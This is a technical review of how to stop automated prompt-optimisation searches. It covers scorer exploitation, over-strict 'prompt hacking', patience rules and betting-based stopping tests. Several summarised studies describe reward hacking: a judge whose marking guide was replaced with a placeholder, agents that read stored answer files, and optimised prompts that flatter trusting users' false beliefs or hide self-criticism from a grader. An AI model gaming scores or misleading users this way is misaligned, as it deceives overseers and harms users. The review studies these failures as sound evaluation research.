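The results after five rounds of essay revision are a poor guide to five rounds of prompt search. The router company's judge grades each reply without seeing earlier rounds, so the condition that mattered most in the essay experiment is missing. However, greedy acceptance selects for whatever the judge prefers, which the essay loop didn't do. A prompt loop also produces a reusable instruction rather than a single essay.

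### Production loops that followed a faulty score

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of running prompt loops on contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. These are one author's observations of production systems, not a controlled experiment. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases each, a run lasted about five rounds, and each pass rate comes from a single evaluation.

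One of these loops produced the rise in pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. An agent was checking contract clauses against company policy, and an LLM judge compared its explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms. The loop changed the prompt to make every explanation start with a fixed preamble full of those terms. Since the agent's precision hadn't changed, the whole increase was scorer error, as with candidate B.

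The exact size of the increase is uncertain. No compliance suite had more than 19 cases, and no single set that small can produce both percentages. The two rates must therefore cover different sets of cases (3 of 13 and 8 of 10 would fit) or combine several suites. Repeating an evaluation usually changed the result by at most one case, so the increase is probably real even if it is based on few cases.

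In another case, the loop rewrote the instructions of a judge that scored code from 1 to 5, to bring its scores closer to a set of reference scores. The proposer replaced the entire marking guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the software couldn't read, so the software recorded a default score of 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the typical reference score than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop accepted the change. A person noticed the problem during an audit.

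The most harmful example came from wrong labels. A software bug had marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a mistake. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The score rose while the agent lost a real ability, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

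A shorter search might have avoided these changes, but not a fourth problem, which was that some agents could read files on the test machine and found stored copies of the correct answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, while the same instructions passed only 68.1% in a clean environment. Access to the answers inflates the score of every prompt, including the seed, so limiting the number of rounds doesn't reduce the inflation.

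Wahi also describes a risk similar to that of the shared context in the essay experiment. In Wahi's current system, a second model reviews each proposed change before the loop tests it. If the reviewer rejects the change, the proposer can try again up to three times, with access to the earlier objections. Wahi warns that these retries can teach the proposer to satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the prompt.

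On the largest suite, one optimisation pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats the similar gains as evidence that the improvement generalised beyond the training cases. But the held-out gain is only two cases, and repeating the evaluation could change one of them.

Wahi also measured every round of one loop, though that loop tuned the code judge. Over six rounds, the judge exactly matched the reference score for 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 of 54 code directories. The first round used the original instructions, and the next four changed the marking guide or added checking steps without any benefit. The sixth made the judge write its reasons before its score and produced the only clear gain. The extra rounds did no lasting damage in this loop. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to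 match them had scored the other 39, so most of these results measure agreement with another model.

For the same reason, the drop that Wahi reports between tuning and full testing is hard to interpret. The judge matched 80% of the engineers' scores on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9% of the scores on the full set. If the full set includes those 15, the judge matched about 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. Part of the drop probably occurred because selection inflated the tuning result, but part may come from the change from human to model labels.

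### Prompts that are stricter than the task

A prompt can also raise its score by asking for more than the task requires. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) calls this prompt hacking and defines it as adding unnecessary restrictions that make an output more likely to meet the criteria. If a task allows 300 words, for example, a hacked prompt might set the limit at 200.

Singhal and colleagues compared their optimiser, PrefPO, with TextGrad on 148 writing tasks with requirements that software can check, such as word limits and banned words. Both methods optimised a separate prompt for each task over 15 rounds. In each PrefPO round, an LLM compares the outputs of two prompts from a pool, chooses one and explains why. Another model call uses the explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

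One task asked for a poem that ends with a particular sentence, about two people who meet in a coffee shop. TextGrad expanded this request to 4,002 characters. Its prompt banned apostrophes, contractions, quotation marks and accented letters from the whole poem and added a long list of checks to run before answering. PrefPO's prompt was 350 characters, and both prompts passed every test of the required ending.

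An LLM judge checked for prompt hacking, with the result decided by majority vote over three attempts. The table also includes PrefPO-Minimal, a version that tells the proposer to make as few changes as possible.

| Prompts | Judge found hacking | Average length compared with the original | Tasks where all 20 test outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 | – |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 times | 84.5% |
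| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 2.2 times | 75.7% |

The length figures are averages over all the prompts the searches produced, including intermediate ones. The pass rates of TextGrad and PrefPO are too close to separate statistically, so TextGrad's additional restrictions had little measurable benefit.

These hacking rates depend entirely on the LLM judge. Sixteen researchers and engineers at the company that developed PrefPO rated a small sample of prompts, but only for readability, level of detail and ease of maintenance, and they agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The hacking judge's three votes were unanimous for 83 to 91% of prompts, depending on the method, but a model can make the same mistake three times. The judge also flagged hacking in 12.8% of the original prompts, before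 any optimisation.

Prompt length complicates the comparison between methods, which Singhal and colleagues reasonably consider more meaningful than the absolute rates. The judge had to examine every line and flag a prompt if it found even one unnecessary restriction. A prompt 14.7 times as long gives the judge many more chances to find one, rightly or wrongly.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much harm the restrictions do. Singhal and colleagues argue that the restrictions make responses worse in ways the score misses, but they had no one rate the responses. A limit of 280 words instead of 300 may be a sensible safety margin, while a ban on contractions could easily make a poem worse. The judge found an unnecessary restriction in 85.8% of prompts, but the share of prompts that produced worse writing is unknown.

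Both methods ran for 15 rounds, so the number of rounds can't explain the difference between them. TextGrad keeps revising the same prompt, so each round can add restrictions to those already there. PrefPO often returns to an earlier prompt, because it chooses two from the pool and rewrites the loser. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this leaves fewer opportunities for restrictions to accumulate. They also suggest that comparing two outputs leads to more cautious edits than scoring one, but they didn't test the two explanations separately.

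### Finding an exploit by reading the prompt

Anyone who reads the prompt can at least see restrictions like these. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested whether more serious exploits are also visible in the prompt. They built three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards and used GEPA to optimise a system prompt for each.

In the first task, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In the second, simulated users described false or speculative beliefs. The reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical users. In the third, the model had to build a chain of linked words and then criticise its own work. An LLM grader read the criticism, so a model could score better by hiding its mistakes.

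GEPA often found the exploit and described it in the prompt. In the task with false beliefs, one optimised prompt told the model to look through the user's history for signs of blind trust, then debunk the beliefs of sceptical users and confirm those of trusting ones. In all three tasks, most prompts that caused frequent reward hacking also described the strategy. Models that learned to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning.

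The researchers then used an LLM to remove the exploitative instructions and leave the rest of each prompt unchanged. In general, the proxy reward fell, the model exploited the reward less often and the true reward rose. Because the legitimate improvements stayed in place, this is unusually direct evidence that the exploits were lowering true quality. However, the experiment compares finished prompts and doesn't track quality over the rounds. Biddulph and Carroll also chose rewards that were easy to exploit, so the results can't show how common such faults are in practice.

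Removing the obvious instructions reduced hacking but didn't always eliminate it. In one edited prompt, the remaining text described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script. If a question contained a fake grading script, this description made the model more likely to copy the answer from that script. In another, a list of suggested jargon led the model to support users' false beliefs with pseudoscience.

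An exploit can also be missing from the prompt because the model already uses it without being told. In an early version of the word task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so no instruction to omit it was needed. If the router company's task model already uses a phrase that the judge overrates, nobody will find the phrase by reading the changes to the prompt.

### Damage that came from an output limit

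*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) provides the main evidence against assuming that prompt search damages whatever the score leaves out. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the main runs, then ran three optimisers (GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad) three times each on each of three tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the proposer.

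The largest effects appeared on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The seed prompt asked for only a single JSON object (a structured format that software can read). It also asked the model to cite supporting paragraphs, keep the answer within 20 words and decline to answer if the information was missing. The optimisers were scored only on whether the answer exactly matched the correct one.

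Han and Kim compared the seed with each finished prompt on 450 test questions, using fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. For each requirement, they subtracted the percentage of questions on which the seed broke it from the percentage on which the finished prompt did. Citation errors rose by 10.7 to 41.6 percentage points, while exact matches rose by 21 to 34 points.

Han and Kim noticed that citation, length and refusal errors rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. The optimised prompts often made the model write out its reasoning before giving the JSON object. Every response had a limit of 200 tokens, and many reached it before the answer appeared. Han and Kim's rules counted a response without a readable object as breaking every content requirement. Such responses accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation errors. All 1,629 unreadable responses across the two question-answering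 tasks were exactly 200 tokens long.

They ran the HotpotQA prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens and changed nothing else. The table gives the average of three runs per optimiser. A negative change means the optimised prompt broke the requirement less often than the seed.

| Measure | Token limit | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable responses | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
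| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact matches | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Change in citation errors | 200 | – | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Change in length errors | 200 | – | +26.6 | +46.1 | +13.6 |
| | 1,024 | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in failures to decline | 200 | – | +18.9 | +22.4 | +10.4 |
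| | 1,024 | – | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

With the higher limit, the apparent damage to content disappeared and the prompts became more accurate. MIPROv2 went from least to most accurate of the three optimisers. The other two tasks gave little reason for concern even at the original limits. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions, the optimised prompts declined unanswerable questions more reliably than the seed prompt did. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the seed prompt already scored 90.8% and optimisation hardly changed anything.

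The 200-token limit was still a problem for anyone who has to use it, since up to 47% of responses contained no answer. Exact match counted those responses as wrong, so the prompts weren't exploiting a flaw in the score. The optimisers selected these prompts anyway because written reasoning added more correct answers than the limit cut off.

At 1,024 tokens, the model still wrote text before the JSON object in 26 to 62% of responses, compared with 2.7% under the seed, and a program that accepts only JSON would reject all of these. Under the seed, the model usually wrapped the object in code markers instead, so it also broke the JSON-only rule on about 90% of questions. The instruction to follow each requirement was still present in 61 of 63 cases, so checking the optimised prompt for it would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

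Han and Kim also tried to protect the requirements during the search by scoring any response that broke one as zero. With a 200-token limit, GEPA's share of strictly correct JSON on HotpotQA rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but its exact matches fell by 6 points. TextGrad's formatting also improved, but its exact matches fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the seed prompt in all six runs on the question-answering tasks. In a separate test, they rejected any finished prompt that increased errors on any requirement. This rule rejected every optimised prompt for HotpotQA, including those that were far better with a higher token limit.

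Han and Kim decided to test the 1,024-token limit only after seeing the first results, so that part of their study wasn't preregistered. The searches were small, with at most 500 calls to the task model and between 1 and 10 different prompts per run. With so few runs, Han and Kim could have missed changes smaller than about 15 points. The study used fixed scoring rules, so its results don't contradict Wahi's observation that a prompt can exploit an LLM judge's preferences.

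A prompt search can also reduce accuracy without exploiting a judge. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues found that when GEPA started from a defective seed prompt, it lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50% on GSM8K, a benchmark with fixed answers. They attribute the drop to how GEPA diagnoses failures, which can lead to changes that don't address the real problem.

### When in a run exploitation appears

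The essay experiment is the only one of these studies with human ratings for every round. Its judge's scores became too high as soon as the model started rewriting, and for GPT-3.5 the human scores fell in the fifth and last round. A prompt loop could inflate the judge's scores without lowering the human ones.

Wahi's cases suggest that a single change can be enough. One rewrite replaced the marking guide, and another added the preamble of favoured terms. In about 50 rounds across the ten suites, automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. The largest losses therefore came suddenly, without a gradual decline that someone could have followed. Han and Kim's optimisers likewise tried no more than ten different prompts before finding ones that triggered long reasoning.

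Singhal and colleagues tracked pass rates over time, but not hacking. After five rounds, PrefPO had a prompt that passed all 20 tests for 78% of tasks, and TextGrad had one for 76%. After ten rounds the figures were 82% and 81%, and after fifteen they were 82% and 85%. Most of the improvement came early, but the pass rates don't show whether the unnecessary restrictions appeared at the same time or accumulated later.

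If the restrictions mostly appear after round five, stopping there would avoid most of them but lose a few points, whereas no cap could keep the first large gains without the restrictions if the two appear together. Singhal and colleagues measured the length and repetition of the intermediate prompts, so running their hacking judge on the same prompts could help show when the restrictions appear, at least for these tasks and within the limits of that judge.

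## Fixed caps and patience rules

Nobody has measured the round at which a typical prompt search starts to do harm, so people usually stop their searches with a fixed cap or a patience rule. Unlike a cap, a patience rule depends on the proxy score, because it ends the search after a set number of rounds without enough improvement.

### Where the usual caps come from

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, an early prompt-search loop. One model call describes why a prompt failed on some items, another edits the prompt based on that description, and the loop keeps the four best prompts for the next round. *Introducing MAPO* (2024) modifies ProTeGi by basing the written feedback on items the prompt got right instead of those it got wrong. *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering*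 (Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan, 2025) presented SOPL, a method for cases where each evaluation uses a lot of resources, and compared it with EvoPrompt, which evolves new prompts from a population of existing ones.

The table lists the limits for these and other optimisers. The EvoPrompt and GEPA rows show settings from other researchers' experiments, which may not be the defaults.

| Optimiser | Limit | Reason for the limit |
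|---|---|---|
| ProTeGi | 6 rounds, with up to 8 new candidates from each of 4 prompts | None for the 6 rounds; 8 candidates to save computation |
| MAPO | Same as ProTeGi | Comparison with ProTeGi |
| OPRO | 200 rounds of up to 8 candidates | None for the 200 rounds |
| SOPL | 30 candidates, each scored on up to 100 items | Cost of evaluation |
| EvoPrompt, as run by Wang and colleagues | Population of 10, with as many scoring calls as SOPL | Equal cost |
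| MIPROv2 in DSPy | Light, medium or heavy preset | Cost |
| GEPA, as run by Hu and Tang | 1,000 to 4,000 scoring calls | Comparison of search lengths |

None of these limits was set to prevent overfitting, and they allow very different amounts of search. ProTeGi can produce up to 168 candidates (8 in the first round and 32 in each of the other five), SOPL tests 30, and OPRO can test 1,600. On GSM8K, OPRO scored each candidate on about 260 problems, so a full run takes roughly 420,000 scoring calls, compared with at most 3,000 for a full SOPL run.

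Yang and colleagues compared 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates per round, keeping the total number of candidates fixed, and eight did best overall. This shows how to divide 1,600 candidates into rounds, but not whether a search needs that many.

### ProTeGi's early peak

Pryzant and colleagues also measured ProTeGi's test score after every round on four classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech and fake news. They report that the score peaked at around three rounds on all four tasks, and suggest that the search had begun to overfit or had become stuck. Further rounds would make the prompt worse if the search is overfitting, but would only waste money if it is stuck.

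The evidence for a decline is weak. On two of the tasks the prompts improved quickly and kept their gains, and on the other two the scores hardly changed. Each test set had 150 items, so a score near 85% has a standard error of about 3 points, and a peak among six such scores can easily be due to chance. The reported figure was also the highest test score among the four prompts the loop had kept, which inflates it somewhat.

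The task model was a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the result is mostly of historical interest. Because the scores came from comparing the model's answers with known labels, the result also doesn't show how soon a search exploits an LLM judge. It didn't change practice much. ProTeGi kept its default of six rounds, and MAPO copied that default in its experiments a year later.

### MAPRO's patience rule

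Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *MAPRO*, optimise the prompts of several models that pass work to one another. Their search ends with a patience rule. Let $S^{(t)}$ be the validation score of the best set of prompts in round $t$, and let $\Delta S_t=S^{(t)}-S^{(t-1)}$ be the gain over the previous round. The search stops when

$$\max\left(\Delta S_t,\ \Delta S_{t-1},\ \ldots,\ \Delta S_{t-T+1}\right)\le\varepsilon.$$

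In words, it stops when none of the last $T$ rounds gained more than $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues give $T=3$ as an example.

Suppose the router company uses this rule with $T=3$ and $\varepsilon=1$ point. The table shows two invented searches that have the same scores up to round 5.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 62 | 70 | 74 | 74.5 | 74 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 74 | 75 |
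| Search 2 | 62 | 70 | 74 | 74.5 | 74 | 74.5 | 81 | 82 | 82.5 |

After round 4, the last three gains are 4, 0.5 and −0.5 points. The largest is above 1, so the search continues. After round 5, the last three are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the search stops. Stopping is a good decision in search 1, because three more rounds would have added only half a point. In search 2, the search stops one round before a gain of 6.5 points, which we can suppose is real. Nothing in the scores up to round 5 distinguishes the two cases. With $T=4$, the company would have reached the gain in search 2 and run one unnecessary round in search 1.

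Real searches can also go through long periods with little improvement. In one of Yang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, OPRO found a prompt with 78.2% training accuracy after five or six rounds (the paper gives both numbers), but didn't find its best prompt until round 107, about 800 candidates later. The best prompt was two to four points better, depending on whether its 80.2% is training or test accuracy, which the paper labels inconsistently.

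Yang and colleagues started from an empty seed prompt that had a training accuracy of 64.0% on a task about working out when someone could have visited a place. The later prompts they list scored 42.0% in round 2, 54.0% in round 18 and 72.0% in round 41. If no other prompt beat the seed before round 41, a rule that stopped after 30 rounds without an improvement on the seed would have missed the 72.0% prompt.

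### How noise, rejections and exploitation affect the rule

Noise can keep a search going after it has stopped improving. Suppose the company scores its prompt on new tickets every round, the prompt's true quality never changes, and $\varepsilon=0$. MAPRO's rule then stops only when chance produces three drops in a row. Four random scores have a 1 in 24 chance of being in descending order, and it takes about 30 scores on average for this to happen.

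The wait is long because the rule compares each score with the previous one, so a recovery from an unlucky round counts as a gain. A patience rule that compares each score with the best so far would stop after about six scores on average, because new records become rarer. But one very lucky score can make this rule count later improvements as failures.

Greedy acceptance on a reused selection set removes most of this noise, but the incumbent's score doesn't change when the loop rejects every candidate, so the patience rule only counts consecutive rounds without an accepted change. Hu and Tang's greedy loops accepted a change in about 23% of rounds with 256 selection items. If that rate were constant, the chance of no accepted change would be 46% over any three consecutive rounds and 7% over ten. In practice, acceptances become rarer as the search continues, so a patience limit that suits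 the early rounds is too short for the later ones.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ also has to fit the size of the selection set. On 16 tickets, one more passing ticket raises the score by 6.25 points, so a tolerance of 1 point has the same effect as zero. On a large set, a tolerance of 1 point would end a search that gains 0.8 points every round, even though ten such rounds would add 8 points.

Scorer error is a more serious problem because a longer patience or a larger test set can't solve it. Suppose each round adds another phrase that the judge overrates, so the pass rate rises by 2 points while the staff's ratings fall by 1. The patience rule never stops this search because the pass rate keeps rising. After ten rounds, the pass rate is 20 points higher and the staff's ratings are 10 points lower. A search that isn't exploiting the judge stops within a few rounds once it runs out of improvements.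 A patience rule can therefore allow the most rounds for searches that exploit the judge.

### Patience compared with a fixed budget

Wang and colleagues directly compared patience with fixed caps using SOPL, a prompt search method. SOPL describes each prompt by five features, such as its template, its examples and the tone it asks for, which give 27,360 combinations. A statistical model predicts how well each combination will work, and SOPL tests the one whose result should most improve its final choice. They ran it 20 times on each of 13 difficult language tasks with GPT-3.5 and scored the prompts against known answers. Their patience rule stopped the search after 5 or 10 steps without an improvement in the best validation score, or after 30 steps in total.

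| Stopping rule | Average steps used | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 30 | 30 | 62.8 |
| Cap of 20 | 20 | 61.7 |
| Cap of 10 | 10 | 58.0 |
| Patience of 10 | 16.9 | 60.6 |
| Patience of 5 | 8.5 | 57.1 |

A patience of 10 saved 44% of the steps and lost 2.2 points, and a patience of 5 saved 72% and lost 5.7 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that patience can reduce the number of evaluations without much loss of performance, but a fixed cap can do the same. A straight line between the results for caps of 10 and 20 gives a score of 60.6 at 16.9 steps, exactly what patience achieved. With two simpler ways of choosing the next prompt, patience scored 0.1 and 0.2 points below the corresponding line. Adapting the stopping point to the score therefore had no visible benefit over a fixed cap of the same average length.

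One reason may be that the stopping time contained little information. If the prompts had arrived in random order with no tied scores, a patience of 10 would have stopped the search after about 18 steps on average, and a patience of 5 after about 10. The actual searches stopped slightly earlier. All three ways of choosing prompts also stopped after 16 to 17 steps, even though their test scores differed by up to 4 points.

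SOPL's average test score was still rising between 20 and 30 steps, so the experiment doesn't support stopping early to protect against overfitting. The scores came from known answers, so the experiment can't show what happens with an exploitable judge.

### When successive texts become similar

Some stopping rules depend on whether the text is still changing, not on its score. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) studies models that repeatedly refine a text. The changes shrink roughly exponentially to a small remaining level, and the paper suggests stopping when they stay below a threshold for several rounds, if necessary requiring a stable word count too.

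Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a similar rule. One model drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it, for up to six rounds. An embedding model turns each draft into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. If $e_t$ is the vector for draft $t$, the change from the previous draft is

$$d_t=1-\cos(e_t,e_{t-1}),$$

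which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The loop stops when $d_t$ is below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. Waiting for two rounds matters because the changes shrink unevenly. They became smaller at every step in only about 5% of cases.

Shrivastava replayed each rule on the same drafts for 60 test questions from HotpotQA. An LLM judge scored the answers between 0 and 1. Changes are relative to always running six rounds.

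| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar drafts | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Cap of 3 | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Cap of 1 | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |

The similarity rule saved tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but both fixed caps did too, and they saved more. The gain of 0.030 from using only the first draft was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). HotpotQA answers are short, and Shrivastava notes that a good first draft often leaves little to improve. Another version of the rule also asked the judge for a score every round and stopped when the score no longer rose. It stopped after 2.4 rounds on average, but judging made it use 129% more tokens than the six-round loop. A prompt loop wouldn't need these extra tokens, since it scores its candidates anyway.

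When successive drafts are similar, further rounds are unlikely to change the text much if the loop continues in the same way, but the text may still be bad. A model can settle on a wrong answer, and a prompt search can settle on a phrase that the judge overrates. Similarity scores can also miss large changes. In one of Shrivastava's examples, the draft grew from 82 words to 162 over two rounds while $d_t$ stayed at 0.027 or less.

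The connection between wording and quality is even weaker for prompts. Yang and colleagues tested three similar instructions on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8%, "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%. A similarity rule for prompt search should therefore compare the replies two prompts produce on the same tickets. It also has to compare new candidates with the incumbent, because if it compared only successive incumbents, every rejected round would look like perfect convergence.

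### Choosing which prompt to return

The decision to stop determines how much the company spends on the search, but the loop doesn't have to return its latest prompt. The company can save every incumbent and choose among them afterwards. This is particularly useful with a patience rule, which usually stops the search several rounds after the last real improvement.

To estimate how much a better choice could achieve, Shrivastava picked the draft that the judge scored highest for each question. This raised the average score by 0.115 compared with the sixth draft. Shrivastava concludes that a much better round usually exists and that the hard problem is finding it.

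That conclusion is too strong because the same judge's scores were used both to select the best draft and to measure its advantage, which is the winner's curse again. The highest of six equally good drafts would score 0.115 above average if the judge's random error had a standard deviation of about 0.09. Shrivastava describes the judge as noisy but scored each draft only once, so the experiment can't separate real differences between rounds from luck.

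Choosing among saved prompts has the same problem if the company uses the original selection scores. Under greedy acceptance, the last incumbent always has the highest of these scores, so the company would choose it again. Scoring the incumbents on new tickets would remove most of the luck, and choosing among only a handful would add little inflation. But the judge would still give a higher score to a prompt that exploits it, so finding an earlier and better prompt in that case requires evidence from outside the judge, such as staff ratings of the saved incumbents.

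### When a fixed cap is the better choice

A stopping rule that depends on the score can work very well if the score is reliable. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) had three commercial models improve computer programs for up to ten rounds. A program scored 0 if it failed its tests, and otherwise between 0 and 1 depending on its speed and memory use. The loop kept the best version so far. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

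If a full point of score is worth $\beta$ dollars and a round costs $c$, another round pays for itself when

$$\beta\times\text{expected gain}>c.$$

Hammar and colleagues prove that if expected gains shrink as the score rises, the best policy is to stop once the score passes a fixed threshold. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a round cost about one cent, so if a perfect program is worth one dollar more than a useless one, the loop should continue only while the expected gain in score is above 0.01. The researchers estimated the expected gains from 50 programming tasks and tested the rule on 50 others. For every model and every value of $\beta$ they tried, the rule balanced score and cost better than fixed caps of one to six rounds.

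The router company's score comes from a judge that can be wrong, whereas the tests directly measured what the programmers wanted. The company also runs only one search, for one prompt. Hammar and colleagues' rule could stop early on programs that were already fast and spend more rounds on slow ones. A single prompt search can't shift rounds between tasks this way, and it usually doesn't have 50 earlier searches to learn from.

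A fixed cap is better when the judge may be exploitable and nobody is checking its scores against gold judgements. It can't detect exploitation, but it limits how many chances the search has to find a phrase that the judge overrates. Once the search finds such a phrase, a patience rule makes the problem worse, because the jump in score restarts the count and gives the search at least $T$ more rounds. A cap is also better when the selection set is very small, because a chance gain on one ticket can restart a patience rule's count.

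A patience rule makes more sense when the score is based on known answers or reliable tests, there are a few hundred selection items, and each round is expensive. Even then, it should run within a fixed cap, as in SOPL, so that it can only shorten the search. A formal sequential test can replace the arbitrary tolerance $\varepsilon$, but it still depends on the same score.

The published defaults are a poor guide for setting the cap because they range from 6 to 200 rounds for reasons unrelated to overfitting. The company would do better to run its own search once or twice for longer than it expects to need, save each prompt that becomes the best so far, and have staff rate the replies those prompts produce on held-out tickets. It can then set the cap near the point where the ratings stopped improving, at least until it changes one of the models.

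## Stopping when evidence shows that further gains are too small

A patience rule counts rounds without an accepted change, so it treats a candidate that narrowly missed acceptance the same as one that made the assistant much worse, even though the loop has already scored both. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) describes a method that uses the scores of all candidates, including rejected ones, to decide when to stop a search and which prompt to return. The method needs no extra model calls and doesn't change how the loop proposes or accepts prompts.

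Most of their tests use *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), an optimiser that edits a skill document. This document is a set of reusable instructions that goes into the model's context and works like a long prompt. SkillOpt accepts edits greedily, based on scores on a fixed selection set. In the original experiments, the final documents came from only one to four accepted edits, so most candidates were rejected.

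### Betting against further gains

For each ticket, the method records a paired outcome $X$, which is +1 if the candidate passes and the incumbent fails, −1 if the incumbent passes and the candidate fails, and 0 if they agree. The average of $X$ over the selection set is the candidate's measured gain. The user chooses $\varepsilon$, the smallest expected gain that would justify another round. The main experiments use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ (1 percentage point). The method assumes that candidates still gain at least $\varepsilon$ on average and tests for evidence against this assumption.

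It measures the evidence by betting, a standard technique in sequential statistics. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every ticket that gains have fallen below $\varepsilon$. Each ticket multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1+\lambda(\varepsilon-X),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 0.5, is the size of the bet. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the factor is 0.505 for a win by the candidate, 1.505 for a loss and 1.005 for a tie. If the candidates really gain at least 1 point on average, the bets are fair at best and the gambler can't expect to make money. A large wealth is therefore evidence that the gains have become too small.

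Suppose the router company runs its loop on 200 tickets with one candidate per round. The first candidate wins 14 tickets and loses 4, so the loop accepts it. The second wins 1 and loses 3, which multiplies the wealth by

$$0.505\times1.505^3\times1.005^{196}\approx4.58.$$

The table continues the example for four rounds. A new gambler starts in every round, and the last three columns show the wealth of those who started in rounds 1, 2 and 3.

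| Round | Wins, losses, ties | Factor for the round | Started in round 1 | Started in round 2 | Started in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, 4, 182 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | – | – |
| 2 | 1, 3, 196 | 4.58 | 0.004 | 4.58 | – |
| 3 | 2, 2, 196 | 1.54 | 0.006 | 7.03 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 198 | 6.08 | 0.04 | 42.7 | 9.34 |

The first gambler lost nearly everything on the good first candidate. By round 4, this gambler would still need to multiply the remaining wealth more than 500 times to reach 20, which is why the method starts again in every round. If $W_t^{(s)}$ is the wealth after round $t$ of the gambler who started in round $s$, the search stops when

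$$\max_{1\le s\le t}W_t^{(s)}\ge\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The parameter $\delta$ controls false alarms. Yin and colleagues use 0.05, so the threshold is 20, and the company's search stops after round 4.

The richest gambler at that point started in round 2, so the method estimates that worthwhile gains ended there. It returns the incumbent from just before that round, which the loop accepted in round 1. In this example the loop rejected all later candidates, so it would have returned the same prompt anyway. The result differs when the loop has accepted a few tiny improvements since the estimated turning point, because the method discards them. Unlike picking the saved prompt with the highest selection score, this doesn't favour the luckiest one.

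Yin and colleagues prove that the estimated turning point becomes more accurate as the selection set grows, but the proof assumes a fixed bet size and a single, lasting change from worthwhile to worthless rounds. A search that stalls and then recovers breaks the second assumption. Their main experiments also adjust the bet size, setting it to

$$\lambda=\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma^2+\hat\mu^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is how far the average gain since the gambler's start has fallen below $\varepsilon$, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcomes. They limit the result to between 0 and 0.5. With a mixture of three fixed bet sizes instead, the alarm came up to four rounds later, but the estimated turning point was the same in every comparison.

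### What the guarantee covers

As long as every candidate has an expected gain of at least $\varepsilon$, the expected time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ rounds, or 20 rounds when $\delta=0.05$. This guarantee follows from the theory of e-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) introduced in *E-detectors* to detect changes in a stream of data without assuming a particular distribution.

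An average of 20 rounds before a false alarm gives little protection to a 40-round search. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round would meet that guarantee exactly, yet it would stop 87% of worthwhile searches by round 40. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) explains that the same theory limits the chance of a false alarm by round $m$ to at most $m\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, this limit is 20% by round 4 and 50% by round 10, and it is uninformative from round 20 onwards, when it reaches 100%. These are worst cases, and the real rates may be much lower.

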